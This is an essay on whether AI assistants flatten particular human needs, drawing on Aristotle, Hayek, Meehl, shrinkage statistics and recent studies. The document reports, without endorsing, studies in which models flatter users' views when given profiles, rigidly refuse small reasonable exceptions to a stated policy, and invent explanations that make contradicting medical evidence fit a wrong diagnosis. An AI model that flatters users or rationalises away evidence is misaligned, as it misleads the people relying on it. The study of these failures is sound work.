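# Whether AI Can Serve Local, Intimate and Idiosyncratic Needs, or Must Flatten Them

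## Local, intimate and idiosyncratic needs, and the ways a system can flatten them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT learn from the writing and judgments of very many people, then answer one person at a time. Almost a billion people now use general-purpose AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. Some critics argue that such systems must favour what is common over what belongs to one place, one relationship or one person. They call this flattening, meaning any process by which a system replaces what is particular to a case with what is common across cases.

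Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that language models smooth over outliers because they learn to predict text, and prediction favours likely continuations. They argue that people then absorb the smoothed phrasing and the effect spreads. Sandra Matz, a computational social scientist at Columbia Business School, says more bluntly in CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why* that the most likely next word is, "by definition", average.

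The claim runs together several complaints, and some of them are much easier to support than others.

### A eulogy for a village funeral

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to write a eulogy for her grandmother. She will read it aloud in the grandmother's village, which has its own dialect and a funeral custom in which the speaker greets the dead person by the name of their house before using their own name. The grandmother had a private nickname for her granddaughter. The granddaughter can't stand consolation, so she wants no lines about a better place or grief being the price of love.

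The dialect and the greeting are local needs, which depend on the facts or customs of a particular place or community. Any neighbour could explain them, and a folklorist may have written some of them down. The nickname is an intimate need, which depends on facts that only a person or those close to her know, and it isn't in any archive. Her dislike of consolation is an idiosyncratic need because it differs from what otherwise similar people want.

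These needs are hard to meet for different reasons. A system that learns from text will have seen very little of the dialect and none of the nickname. It will have seen a great deal about consolation, but if most grieving granddaughters want some comfort, that evidence will wrongly suggest that this one does too.

People do make requests like this. *ChatGPT use for wedding vows, eulogies stokes dispute over authenticity* (Zahn, 2023) describes a woman who used ChatGPT for her father's eulogy despite her three sisters' misgivings. In Marketplace's *When ChatGPT writes your obituary* (2026), an 80-year-old asks the chatbot for her own obituary. FlowingData (2025) quotes a Washington Post passage in which an executive at Passare, which sells software to funeral homes, says its AI tool has written tens of thousands of obituaries. That is the vendor's own figure, but even a fraction of it would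 be a large number of obituaries.

### How a language model produces the text

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. To write, the computer picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole passage is therefore a product of conditional probabilities:

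$$p(w_1, \dots, w_T) = \prod_{t} p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$$

where $w_{<t}$ stands for everything before token $t$.

Developers build an assistant in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, and an algorithm adjusts its internal connection strengths, or weights, whenever the prediction is poor. The later stages, called post-training, turn the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good answers. In preference training, they also use people's judgments of which answers are better, usually by training a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments.

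The weights normally stay fixed while people use the finished assistant, but the context changes from one request to the next. The context is the text the model receives when it answers, including instructions, documents and stored facts about the user. If the woman types the nickname into her request, it becomes part of the context, even though it was never in the training data.

Personalisation means changing a system's behaviour to suit one particular user. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) write it as a small change to the formula above, in which $p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$ becomes $p(w_t \mid w_{<t}, U_i)$, where $U_i$ is the user. They compare it to tailoring, since a suit off the rack fits people of average build well enough, but a tailor does better for everyone else. Developers can personalise a system by putting a user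 profile in the context, letting the system look up the user's files, or training it further on that user's feedback. Users can state their preferences or give ratings, or the system can infer what they prefer from how they write.

With this in hand, "by definition, average" turns out to be wrong as a description of pretraining. Suppose that in 70% of comparable eulogies the next sentence offers comfort. Pretraining penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever actually came next. If the model gives comfort a probability of $q$, its expected penalty is

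$$-0.7 \log q - 0.3 \log (1-q)$$

which is smallest at $q = 0.7$. So the objective rewards an accurate spread, with the unconsoling 30% still in it. And the spread is conditional: once the context contains "no consolation, please", the relevant eulogies are the ones that follow such a request. Typical output has to come from somewhere else, such as a habit of taking the top option, later training that shifts the spread, or a context that gives no hint of which eulogy this is.

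### Five things that "flattening" can mean

One way a system can flatten needs is by averaging over people. Post-training needs a standard for good answers, which developers often set by pooling people's judgments. In 2024, Kirk and colleagues criticized a "tyranny of the crowdworker", with alignment relying on feedback from typically fewer than 100 people. Developers have since moved part of post-training to machine-generated data and tasks with checkable answers, but no program can check whether a eulogy is good, so the standard there still depends on somebody's taste. If eight in ten raters prefer a comforting last paragraph and training combines their votes into one score, a granddaughter who asks for a eulogy gets the comforting paragraph. Pooling can also produce a text that nobody asked for. If raters split evenly between religious and secular eulogies, the model might learn to write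 vaguely spiritual ones.

Dropping rare content is a different failure, because no majority overrides the granddaughter's wishes. The dialect word for "grandmother" turns into the standard word, and the greeting by house name disappears because the model never learned it. Researchers use the term "long tail" for the many facts, languages, people and situations that each appear rarely in training data. Pretraining pushes only weakly towards learning them. If one training text in ten million is in the village dialect, a model could fail on every one of those texts and its average penalty would barely move. This is the better version of the argument from prediction, and current systems partly support it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that most experts agree AI cannot yet perform equally well in languages with much less digital presence than English.

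Another complaint is that AI gives everyone the same typical answer. An essay in Salon (2025) describes a trial in which the writers asked ChatGPT 100 times, each time as a different customer, to recommend a Baskin-Robbins ice cream. It recommended one of the two most popular flavours 96 times. A best-seller is a sensible guess for a customer who gives no clue to her taste, so the problem shows only across all 100 answers. Similarly, a eulogy that opens with the grandmother's warm kitchen may be fine until mourners hear the same opening at other funerals.

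The best-known evidence for this sameness is weaker than it first appears. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) sampled 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests and scored their similarity on a scale where identical texts get 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity within one model's answers exceeded 0.8, while random pairs of answers scored 0.1 to 0.2. But random pairs mostly answer different requests, so a low score is expected, and the paper calls that score a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and these already scored about 0.7. Some of the effect remains, since the pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these did. Nobody has collected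 a sound set of human answers to the same requests, so we don't know how much narrower the range of models' answers is than that of people's.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers used a river. The study has no human baseline, which matters because people use this metaphor too, as Heraclitus did. The other answers used a wide range of rarer images, including a sculptor, a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher. Much of that range came from answers that listed several metaphors. Among answers that gave only one, 85.1% used a river. Rewording the request helped somewhat. In a check across twelve topics, the strongest rewordings cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be sorted by idea, although the number of distinct ideas did not rise by a statistically reliable amount. So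 these models strongly favor typical answers by default, but they can produce others.

A system can also pull someone towards what is typical of their own history. If a woman's letters are always dry and funny, it might write her a dry, funny eulogy when she wanted a plain one. In *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025), 348 people picked films, books and podcasts from catalogues of 150 items each, and AI agents then picked for them. An agent with no information about the person chose items that were far more popular than the person's own choices (an effect size of 2.20, where 0.8 counts as large). An agent with a 20-line summary of the person's ChatGPT history chose items that were less popular than the person's own. Its choices were also slightly less varied than the person's on one of two measures (an effect size of 0.18), and no different on the other.

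A system can also treat a person as a member of a group. Told only that the user is a young woman from a farming village, it might produce a stereotype of a pious rural grandmother. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, tested this by prompting four models to answer as members of 16 demographic groups and comparing the output with answers from 3,200 people. They distinguish two faults, misportrayal and group flattening. Misportrayal is output that resembles what outsiders think of a group more than what its members say of themselves. For example, one model, answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, mentioned being unable to see the border. Group flattening is output that loses the differences within a group.

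Wang and colleagues attribute group flattening to a training loss that rewards the likelier text. That conclusion is hasty because, as the 70% example shows, the loss also penalizes a model for understating the minority. Their explanation of misportrayal seems stronger. Web text rarely identifies its author, so when it names a group, an outsider may well have written it. The four models date from 2023 and developers have long since replaced them, so the measured effect sizes are out of date, but any model trained on web text still has this gap in its data.

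Finally, using the system can change what people want. Suppose half the village starts bringing assistant-written eulogies to funerals. After a few years, mourners expect the comforting last paragraph, the greeting by house name sounds odd, and the next granddaughter who asks for consolation really wants it. Sourati and colleagues describe a similar loop, in which people adopt the models' common patterns and so make them more common. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) treats this as a trade-off in which a shared assistant may make each writer easier to understand while the population's language grows less varied. This kind of flattening is hard to measure because everybody can be satisfied at every step.

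### When flattening would be inevitable

"Does AI flatten?" is too loose a question to settle. A stricter version starts from what serving a particular need requires:

1. The relevant information reaches the system.
2. The system can represent that information, which means telling this case apart from the common one and producing output that fits it.
3. Its training rewards using the information.

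Flattening is inevitable for a given need only if at least one of these three conditions must fail in any system that learns from many people. A finding that today's assistants usually give the typical answer doesn't establish that. A single such system that meets all three conditions would show that flattening isn't inevitable for that need, though not how often ordinary users get such service. In the same CBS News interview, Matz herself adds that AI apps need not work this way.

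The nickname tests the first condition. No amount of training data supplies it, but the woman can, in one sentence and with a small loss of privacy. The facts she wouldn't think to mention are harder to get. Hardly anyone, for example, lists the words a relative didn't use. CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* describes how Jed Brubaker of the University of Colorado Boulder and his colleagues watched people talk to chatbots that imitated dead relatives. A brief survey of memories was enough to produce an imitation that fascinated them, but they wanted to stop when it said "champ" or "pal" and the relative would never have used the word.

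For the dialect, the second condition is the doubtful one. She could paste in some old speeches, but whether a model can learn enough from them would have to be tested. The river metaphors are a reason not to read too much into defaults here, since a model may be able to produce something it rarely produces unprompted.

Her dislike of consolation easily passes the first two conditions. She can state it in four words of ordinary English. It may fail the third if raters have taught the model that good eulogies comfort people, and the model adds a soothing line anyway. There is some evidence of a weakness here. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgments per example and found that reward models matched human ratings less well on answers that divided people by taste, even where overall quality was similar. But rewarding any use of personal information would not fix this. *Evaluating the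 Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* reports tests of 13 models in which user profiles and stored memories worsened irrelevant personalisation, narrowing of preferences and flattery of the user's views. For example, an assistant with a note that the woman is a vet might put a sick calf in the eulogy. The third condition therefore has to mean that the model is rewarded for using personal information where it bears on the request and for leaving it out elsewhere.

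This test does not measure changes in what people want. A system could meet all three conditions for every villager, year after year, while the villagers' wishes became more alike. Detecting that would require following people over time.

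## The argument that general rules miss the singular case

The worry that a rule made for everyone will fail somebody is much older than machine learning. In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks why people admire someone who departs from the letter of the law. He answers that laws have to be universal, but on some subjects no universal statement is correct. A legislator therefore writes down what holds for the most part, knowing that it will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle attributes these errors to the variety of human affairs, not to the legislator or the law. When a case comes up that the law didn't cover, the right course is to add what the legislator would have said if he had been there. Aristotle calls this equity and compares it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone.

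Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, made a related argument against central economic planning. Much useful knowledge concerns the particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper makes his living by knowing which tramp steamers have empty space, and an estate agent by knowing of openings that will soon be gone. Hayek claimed that such knowledge "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", because statistics lump together items that differ in location, quality and other ways that might matter for a specific decision. He concluded that planners must leave such decisions to the "man on the spot". But the man on the spot also has to fit his plans to everyone else's, and Hayek relied on prices to make this possible. When tin becomes scarce, for example, its price rises, and people use less of it without needing to know why.

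The political scientist James C. Scott took up the theme in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a study of large state projects that failed. States simplify a society to make it "legible", or easy to count and manage from the centre. In Scott's account, disaster also requires an ideology of remaking society by science, an authoritarian state, and a civil society too weak to resist, as quoted in *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), a blog post about the book. Scott contrasts the planners' knowledge with *metis*, a Greek word for the practical skills and acquired intelligence people use in changing surroundings, according to a passage quoted by the Schumacher Center for a New Economics. Metis is harder to pass on than the knowledge of Hayek's shipper, who could write down most of what he knows. Some of it is what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which people have but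 can't fully put into words. A folklorist in the grandmother's village could record the greeting by house name, but the sense of when a speaker has said enough is closer to metis.

Put together, these texts support an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. A general rule sorts cases by features that people chose or recorded in advance, and it treats cases with the same features alike.
2. In some cases, the fact that decides what should happen isn't among those features.
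3. So the rule will get some of those cases wrong, however carefully people made it.
4. A system that learns from many people is a general rule of this kind.
5. So such a system must get some singular cases wrong.

Hayek also recommends letting the person who knows the decisive fact decide. This recommendation needs separate support, because someone can know that fact and still decide badly.

The first three steps are hard to dispute. The fourth is much weaker, because none of the three writers was considering a system that people can talk to. Hayek claimed that local knowledge can't reach a central authority "in statistical form", but a granddaughter can type what she knows into a chat in ordinary sentences.

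### Which group's rate applies to her?

A general rule can use the average for people similar to a given person instead of one average for everybody. But each person is similar to several different groups of people, and their averages differ, so the result depends on which group is used. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

Imagine a survey of 1,000 bereaved grandchildren that asks whether they want consoling lines in the eulogy. The granddaughter comes from a farming village and works as a vet, so she belongs to at least four groups:

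| Group | People surveyed | Want consolation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All grandchildren | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| From farming villages | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Vets | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Vets from farming villages | 4 | 3 | 75% |

All four rates are correct, but an assistant that goes by her village will console her, while one that goes by her job won't. The narrowest group seems most relevant, but it has only four people, so one different answer would move the rate to 50% or 100%. Adding a few more facts about her narrows the group to her alone, and her answer is what we wanted to predict. Statisticians can reduce the problem with shrinkage, which pulls an estimate from a small group towards the average of a larger one, but somebody still has to choose the larger group. That choice needs a reason from outside the survey, such as the thought that vets see a lot of death and may have little patience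 for euphemism.

Statistics can supply the best forecast once somebody has chosen the group. A model that predicts eulogies does best by giving comfort a probability of 70%, its true rate. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, derives the general result for forecasts about people. Let $x$ be the recorded features and $q_x$ the share of people with those features who want consolation. Under any scoring method, the best prediction depends only on $q_x$ and the method, and under common methods such as squared error it is $q_x$ itself. But the derivation takes $x$ as given, so it doesn't address the whole difficulty, which was how to choose $x$.

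Recht also quotes two older writers who disagreed about how far this problem extends. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. He will or he won't, depending on the pattern of his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered such critics in 1952 that if each patient is unique, a doctor's memory of earlier patients is as useless as a table of them. Hill seems right that nobody can do without comparisons. The granddaughter's sister, guessing what she would want, also draws on how she and other people have behaved before. The reference class problem therefore affects human judgment as well as formulas, and can't by itself show that humans do better.

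### A right to be an exception

Any choice of group will misjudge someone. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) proposes a legal protection for the people it misjudges. The paper concerns decisions such as bail, loans and hiring, where a score built from past data helps decide the outcome. A decision-maker could not presume that an accurate rule suits a particular person, and would have to take due care to rule out that the person is an exception before doing them serious harm. American courts already require something similar in sentencing. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a court has to consider the individual offender and the circumstances of the offence.

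Their test has three components. Harm determines how strict the check must be, so a cursory one is enough where a mistake would do the person little harm. Individualisation is how much relevant information about the person the rule uses, so a lending rule that uses age, address and occupation is more individualised than one that uses only age and address. Uncertainty is the doubt that remains after the rule has used that information.

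Cen and Raghavan argue that even extensive individualisation would not make the other two unnecessary, because more information removes only the doubt that comes from ignorance. Some doubt comes from things that haven't happened yet. When a college predicts how an applicant will do, nobody knows whether she will find a tutor or take a part-time job. Their extreme case is a newborn whom the state might confine for life on a prediction that the child will commit murder. Even a rule that used every fact available at birth would leave far too much uncertain to justify that. Extra detail can also increase doubt, because fewer past cases match it, as with the four village vets.

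Cen and Raghavan give no formula for balancing harm against uncertainty, but a textbook calculation shows the idea. Let $p$ be the probability that the rule fits this person, $H$ the harm of penalising an exception, and $B$ the harm of sparing someone whom the rule does fit. Penalising her does less expected harm than sparing her only if

$$p > \frac{H}{H+B}$$

If wrongly jailing someone is nine times as bad as wrongly releasing someone, the court needs to be more than 90% sure.

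The right concerns how officials reach a decision, so they can violate it even when the prediction is correct. A judge who sentenced people by coin toss would sometimes impose the correct sentence but would not give anyone proper consideration.

The right matters little for a eulogy, since the granddaughter can delete any paragraph she dislikes. It matters much more where people can't refuse the output. Cen and Raghavan supported the right partly by arguing that most if not all data-driven rules have fixed inputs, so they can't take in a kind of fact that was absent from the training data, whereas a judge can. That was a fair description of the scoring tools they discussed, but it is less true of language models. These accept any text, though they may not use a new fact well.

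### Meehl's reply: people are bad at spotting exceptions

Hayek's recommendation depends on the person on the spot being able to tell when a case is special. The psychologist Paul Meehl doubted this ability. His book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared forecasts professionals made by judgment with forecasts a clerk could compute from a formula, on questions such as whether a parolee would reoffend. Pollock reproduces the main results in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl counted 16 to 20 usable studies, depending on how strict the criteria are. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the professionals or better.

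One of these studies, by Sarbin, followed 162 first-year students at the University of Minnesota. A clerk predicted each student's first-term grades by putting their school rank and aptitude score into an equation. Counsellors had both numbers as well as personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with the student. The counsellors' forecasts correlated with actual grades at 0.35 for one sex and 0.69 for the other, compared with 0.45 and 0.70 for the clerk's. These differences were not significant, so the extra information about each student did not measurably improve the counsellors' forecasts.

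Half a century later, a meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 comparisons from many fields. By Recht's summary, formulas and other mechanical methods did substantially better in 46% of them, clinicians did substantially better in under 6%, and the two were about level in 48%, which included leads of only a few percentage points. Recht also cites a 2006 meta-analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, in which the formula did better in 52% of 48 predictions and the clinician in 10%.

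Some evidence from medicine points the other way. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that in the few studies available, formulas for diagnosing disease were rarely better than clinical judgment. A method that cleared more people of disease usually missed more diagnoses too. It is therefore too broad to say that formulas beat experts, though the claim that experts rarely beat formulas by much still holds fairly well.

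Most of this research compares people with formulas and doesn't test what happens when a person sees the formula's answer and overrides it, which is what a defender of exceptions wants to allow. One of Meehl's older studies does test this. In it, Melton had 14 counsellors predict the grades of 543 students. Eleven were less accurate than the equation, and the other three were not significantly better. When counsellors knew the equation's prediction before making their own, they still tended to do worse than the equation alone, but this result is only suggestive because it was of borderline significance.

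Meehl himself supplied the standard example of how a general rule can miss the singular case. Suppose a table gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the movies on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put the chance near zero, but the table doesn't account for it. Meehl accepted this, and proposed that we record every claim a clinician makes that a case is different. If her record turns out worse than the table's, he argued, we should ignore her.

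### What the averages leave open

A person could be right about every broken leg and still predict less accurately than the table. Suppose that over 1,000 Fridays, Glotz goes to the movies on 900 and stays at home on 100, and that on ten of those 100 he has a broken leg. Always predicting "movies" is right 90% of the time. A friend notices the leg on all ten Fridays and gains ten correct answers. But she also predicts that he'll stay at home on 50 other Fridays because he looks tired, and on 45 of these he goes anyway. She gets 870 correct answers, or 87%.

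If she had spoken up only about the leg, she would have scored 91%. Grove would have counted that as "about level", because a one-point lead is too small to be substantial. So the 48% of comparisons without a clear winner could include some professionals who reliably catch rare, decisive facts, and an average over all cases is a poor way to detect them. But the same arithmetic supports Meehl on the practical question, because the friend's real skill did her no good while she also kept acting on tired looks.

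Recht thinks the rules of the contest nearly decide the winner. If predictions are scored by their average over cases with recorded features, the best possible prediction for each case is the rate among cases with the same features, so whoever estimates those rates well can hardly lose. This explains why clinicians can't win when both sides have the same data, but not why the counsellors failed to win in Sarbin's study, where they had an interview and the clerk didn't. If the interview added useful information, they should have won.

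Another study in Meehl's book suggests that things went wrong because people are better at noticing relevant factors than at weighing them. Skilled judges read interviews and rated specific factors in each case. A crude index that combined their ratings predicted how the cases turned out, with a correlation of 0.52 in a fresh sample of 47. When the same judges combined the factors in their heads, their predictions had no validity.

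Meehl's evidence therefore weakens Hayek's recommendation more than the argument about rules. It gives a reason to distrust people who say "this one is different", but the formula still gets Glotz wrong on the Friday when his leg is broken. Formulas also become outdated. Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades although they become ineffective within years, which fits Hayek's emphasis on change.

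The reply applies even less well to the eulogy. Meehl restricted his claim to questions with a short list of possible answers, and by Recht's account he thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended ones. A eulogy has no agreed outcome to score it against, and when the granddaughter asks that it offer no consolation, she is stating what she wants rather than predicting a stranger's behaviour.

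### Can a language model notice the broken leg?

Meehl's table couldn't include the broken leg because it had no column for it. A language model takes ordinary text, so if the friend types that Glotz has broken his leg, that fact enters the context. The model's training text also contains plenty about broken legs, even if it never mentions Glotz.

This is the best reason to reject step 4, the claim that a system that learns from many people is a rule with a fixed list of features. The broken leg is an exception to a table about one man's Fridays, but broken legs are common, so a system that has learned from very many people has more to go on when working out how a broken leg affects an evening's plans. Many exceptions are probably like this, new to a particular rule but familiar from elsewhere. The nickname isn't familiar from elsewhere, but the model only has to copy it.

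None of that helps if nobody writes the fact down. In *Unknown is not normal*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) studied systems that compute clinical risk scores from free-text notes. Of 584 real case reports, only 52% contained enough information to settle the patient's risk category. For HEART, one of the six scores and calculators studied, the figure was 13%. A system can fill such gaps by assuming that anything unmentioned is normal, which is a plain form of flattening. In tests on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases, that assumption lowered accuracy to 91.2% and made the system underrate the urgency of 8.5% of patients.

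An alternative design did much better. A language model (Claude Haiku 4.5) extracted the findings from each note, and ordinary code then requested a missing finding only if it could still change the category. Accuracy reached 99.4%, the same as when the system requested every missing item, with about half as many questions (0.92 per case against 1.78). This resembles the division of labour in Meehl's book, where skilled readers picked out the factors and a formula combined them. Invented patients and a simulated clinician are easier to handle than a real emergency department, so the 99.4% is best read as a comparison between designs.

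This method also depends on knowing what might be missing. Code can check a risk score for blank inputs because the inputs are listed, but a eulogy has no such list. An assistant that knows many eulogies use pet names could still ask the granddaughter what her grandmother called her, and so use general knowledge to draw out a singular fact. It is less likely to ask about the order of names in a greeting if it has never come across a village where that order matters.

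Putting a decisive fact in the context isn't always enough, because a model can still mishandle it. *MedEinst* (2026) tests this with medical cases in which one piece of evidence should turn the diagnosis away from the obvious candidate. The name refers to the Einstellung effect, the habit of applying a familiar solution where the case calls for another. The paper sorts errors by DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5 and QwQ-32B, none of them a current leading model, into three kinds. In the first, the model's reasoning never mentions the key evidence. In the second, the reasoning mentions it, but the model still settles on the likeliest diagnosis. In the third, found in more advanced models such as GPT-5, the model invents a mechanism to make the contradictory evidence fit the wrong answer. The analysis doesn't show how common these errors are. In the Glotz example, they would be overlooking the leg, noting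 it but still predicting the movies, and supposing that he'll go on crutches.

Sometimes a model has every relevant fact and still won't make an exception to a rule. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) gave language models and people the same scenarios, each with a stated policy and a reason to depart from it. In one kind of case, a price exceeded the limit by one cent. The models overwhelmingly refused to make exceptions. People were far more flexible and refused less often as the violation got smaller, whereas the models' refusals didn't always follow its size. The models tested are at least a year and a half old, so current ones may refuse at different rates.

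The one-cent case is almost exactly Aristotle's. Whoever set the limit would presumably have waived it if asked, and a good judge would waive it for that reason. Learning from many people doesn't prevent a model from doing the same, since most of those people would waive it too. The paper's remedy is further training on examples of human judgment (supervised fine-tuning).

Such training could make a model too willing to grant exceptions, and then Meehl's check would apply to it as it did to the clinicians. A model that waives the limit over one cent is useful, but one that finds a reason to waive it whenever a seller pushes could easily do worse than a model that never waives it. To tell the useful model from the overly lenient one, developers would have to score exceptions separately from ordinary cases, because exceptions are too rare to change the overall average much.

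## What a model trained on many people can learn about one

Some kinds of model predict the average, but it is unfair to say this of language models. What a model learns depends on its loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. In *Mixture Density Networks*, Bishop (1994) worked out what a flexible enough model with unlimited data would predict under two common losses.

Squared error is the usual loss for predicting quantities. Let $x$ be the information the model receives, $y$ the right answer and $f(x)$ the model's single guess. The expected penalty is

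$$\mathbb{E}[(y - f(x))^2 \mid x] = (f(x) - \mathbb{E}[y \mid x])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(y \mid x)$$

No guess can reduce the variance term, because right answers differ between cases that share the same $x$. The other term is zero when $f(x) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid x]$, the mean of the right answers for that $x$. So a model trained with this loss predicts an average, called the conditional mean.

Pretraining uses cross-entropy instead, which is the logarithmic penalty from the eulogy example. If the model gives a probability $q(y \mid x)$ to every possible answer, the expected penalty is

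$$-\sum_y p(y \mid x) \log q(y \mid x)$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is how often each answer actually follows $x$. As with the eulogies, the penalty is smallest when $q$ equals $p$, so the best model reproduces the whole spread of answers, or the conditional distribution.

Bishop notes that cross-entropy also leads to a kind of average. If we code an answer as 1 when it occurs and 0 when it doesn't, the average of the codes is the share of cases in which it occurs. A model that predicts this average is therefore predicting the answer's probability rather than producing an averaged piece of writing.

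### One letter for a hundred people

If 100 people send an assistant the same request for a thank-you letter, word for word, 60 might want 100 words and 40 might want 400. The mean is 220 words, which suits nobody, although it has the lowest average squared error of any single guess. Bishop points out that an average of correct answers need not be correct. One of his test problems was controlling a robot arm, which can often reach the same point with its elbow up or down but may miss it with a setting halfway between the two.

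A model that has learned the distribution gives 60% to the short letter and 40% to the long one. The assistant still has to produce one letter, and each way of choosing it fails different people:

| Method | Fails, of the 60 who want 100 words | Fails, of the 40 who want 400 words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write 220 words | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Always write 100 words | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Sample in proportion (on average) | 24 | 24 | 48 |
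| Follow a cue that is right 90% of the time | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Sampling fails more people than always writing the common length, but someone who wants 400 words gets them 40% of the time instead of never. Always writing the common length fails the same forty people every time, which is closer to what critics of flattening have in mind. An assistant could also avoid failing anyone by writing both letters or asking which length the person wants.

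The last row of the table needs a cue. Say that 90% of the people who want a long letter write a long request, and 90% of those who want a short one write a short request. By Bayes' rule, the chance that someone who wrote a long request wants 400 words is

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.36}{0.42} \approx 0.86$$

The cue has raised this chance from 40% to about 86%, so 400 words is now the best guess for this person, even though most people still want 100. The common answer is the best guess only while the model has too little information about the person. In this example, a cue has to be right more than 60% of the time to change the answer. A cue that was right 55% of the time would raise the chance to only about 45%, so 100 words would still be the better guess.

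### What a few observations are worth

Evidence about a person often comes as a handful of noisy observations, such as the lengths of the last few letters she kept. Shrinkage combines them with what the system has learned about other people:

$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{her own average} + (1 - w) \times \text{the group's average}, \qquad w = \frac{nt}{nt + s}$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations of her, $t$ is the variance between people and $s$ is the noise in one observation. The weight on her own record grows as observations accumulate. It also grows as people differ more from each other, because data about the group then predict any one member less accurately.

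In this example, $t = 1$, $s = 4$, and a woman's true preference lies two units above the group's average. If preferences follow a bell curve, about one person in twenty is at least that far from the average in either direction. The table shows the average estimate of her preference with shrinkage and the expected squared error of that estimate. The last two columns give the error from using her record alone and the average error with shrinkage across everyone.

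| $n$ | $w$ | Her estimate (truth: 2) | Her error, with shrinkage | Her error, own record alone | Average person's error, with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.72 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 36 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

After one observation, shrinkage removes 80% of her estimated difference from the group average, and the error in her estimate is more than three times the average person's. The formula pulls every estimate toward the group average by the same proportion, so the estimates furthest from the average move the most.

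Yet with a single observation she is better off with shrinkage than without it, because one noisy observation is a poor guide. By the fourth observation she would do better on her own record. Shrinkage hurts a person when her distance from the mean exceeds $\sqrt{2t + s/n}$, which here is 2.45 units for one observation and 1.73 for four. It hurts someone three units out from the start, since the expected error after one observation is 5.92 with shrinkage and 4.00 without it. So errors for unusual people are largest when there are few data, but at that stage only very unusual people would gain from a system that ignored everybody else.

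Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, tested the method on 18 baseball players. They used each player's batting average (the share of attempts that produce a hit) over his first 45 attempts of the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of the season. Their formula put a weight of only 0.21 on the player's own record. Total squared error, on the scale they used, fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the prediction improved for 15 of the 18 players.

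One of the other three was Roberto Clemente, whom they had included because he was an unusually good hitter. He hit .400 in his first 45 attempts, shrinkage cut this to .290, and he then hit .346. Thurman Munson hit .178 in his first 45, shrinkage raised this to .244, and he then hit .316. Clemente really was unusual, while Munson's bad start was misleading. A formula that uses only those 45 attempts can't distinguish the two cases, but anyone who had followed Clemente in earlier seasons could.

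Efron and Morris also tried limiting how far an estimate may move from the player's own record. A mild limit raised Clemente's estimate to .334 and reduced the total error a little further, but it made Munson's estimate worse, because the limit keeps estimates close to unusual records whether those records reflect ability or luck.

Shrinkage also depends on how well the system has described the group. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, had a language model play students who each asked a tutor 24 questions and, for each question, chose between two answers in different teaching styles. On eight new student profiles, learning each student's preferences from scratch removed 30% of the avoidable loss from picking styles at random, while two methods that modelled students as scattered around one average removed 23%.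 But on two other sets of students, one of those two methods removed 37% and 38% of the loss, compared with 27% and 28% for learning from scratch.

A method that learned several types of student, and how much students of each type differ, removed 44% to 48% of the loss across the three sets. It also assigned some probability to a new student being unlike any earlier one, and used only that student's data when data from earlier students didn't improve its predictions. Replacing the learned types with a single type whose students differed little raised the remaining loss by 9% to 30%. The students were simulated, so the study compares methods and doesn't measure anyone's satisfaction. Still, it suggests that learning how people differ is more useful than learning what they are like on average.

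### The same calculation inside a language model

Each writer's earlier sentences help a language model predict the later ones, so training it to predict text by many writers rewards something equivalent to $w$, even though nobody programs $w$ in.

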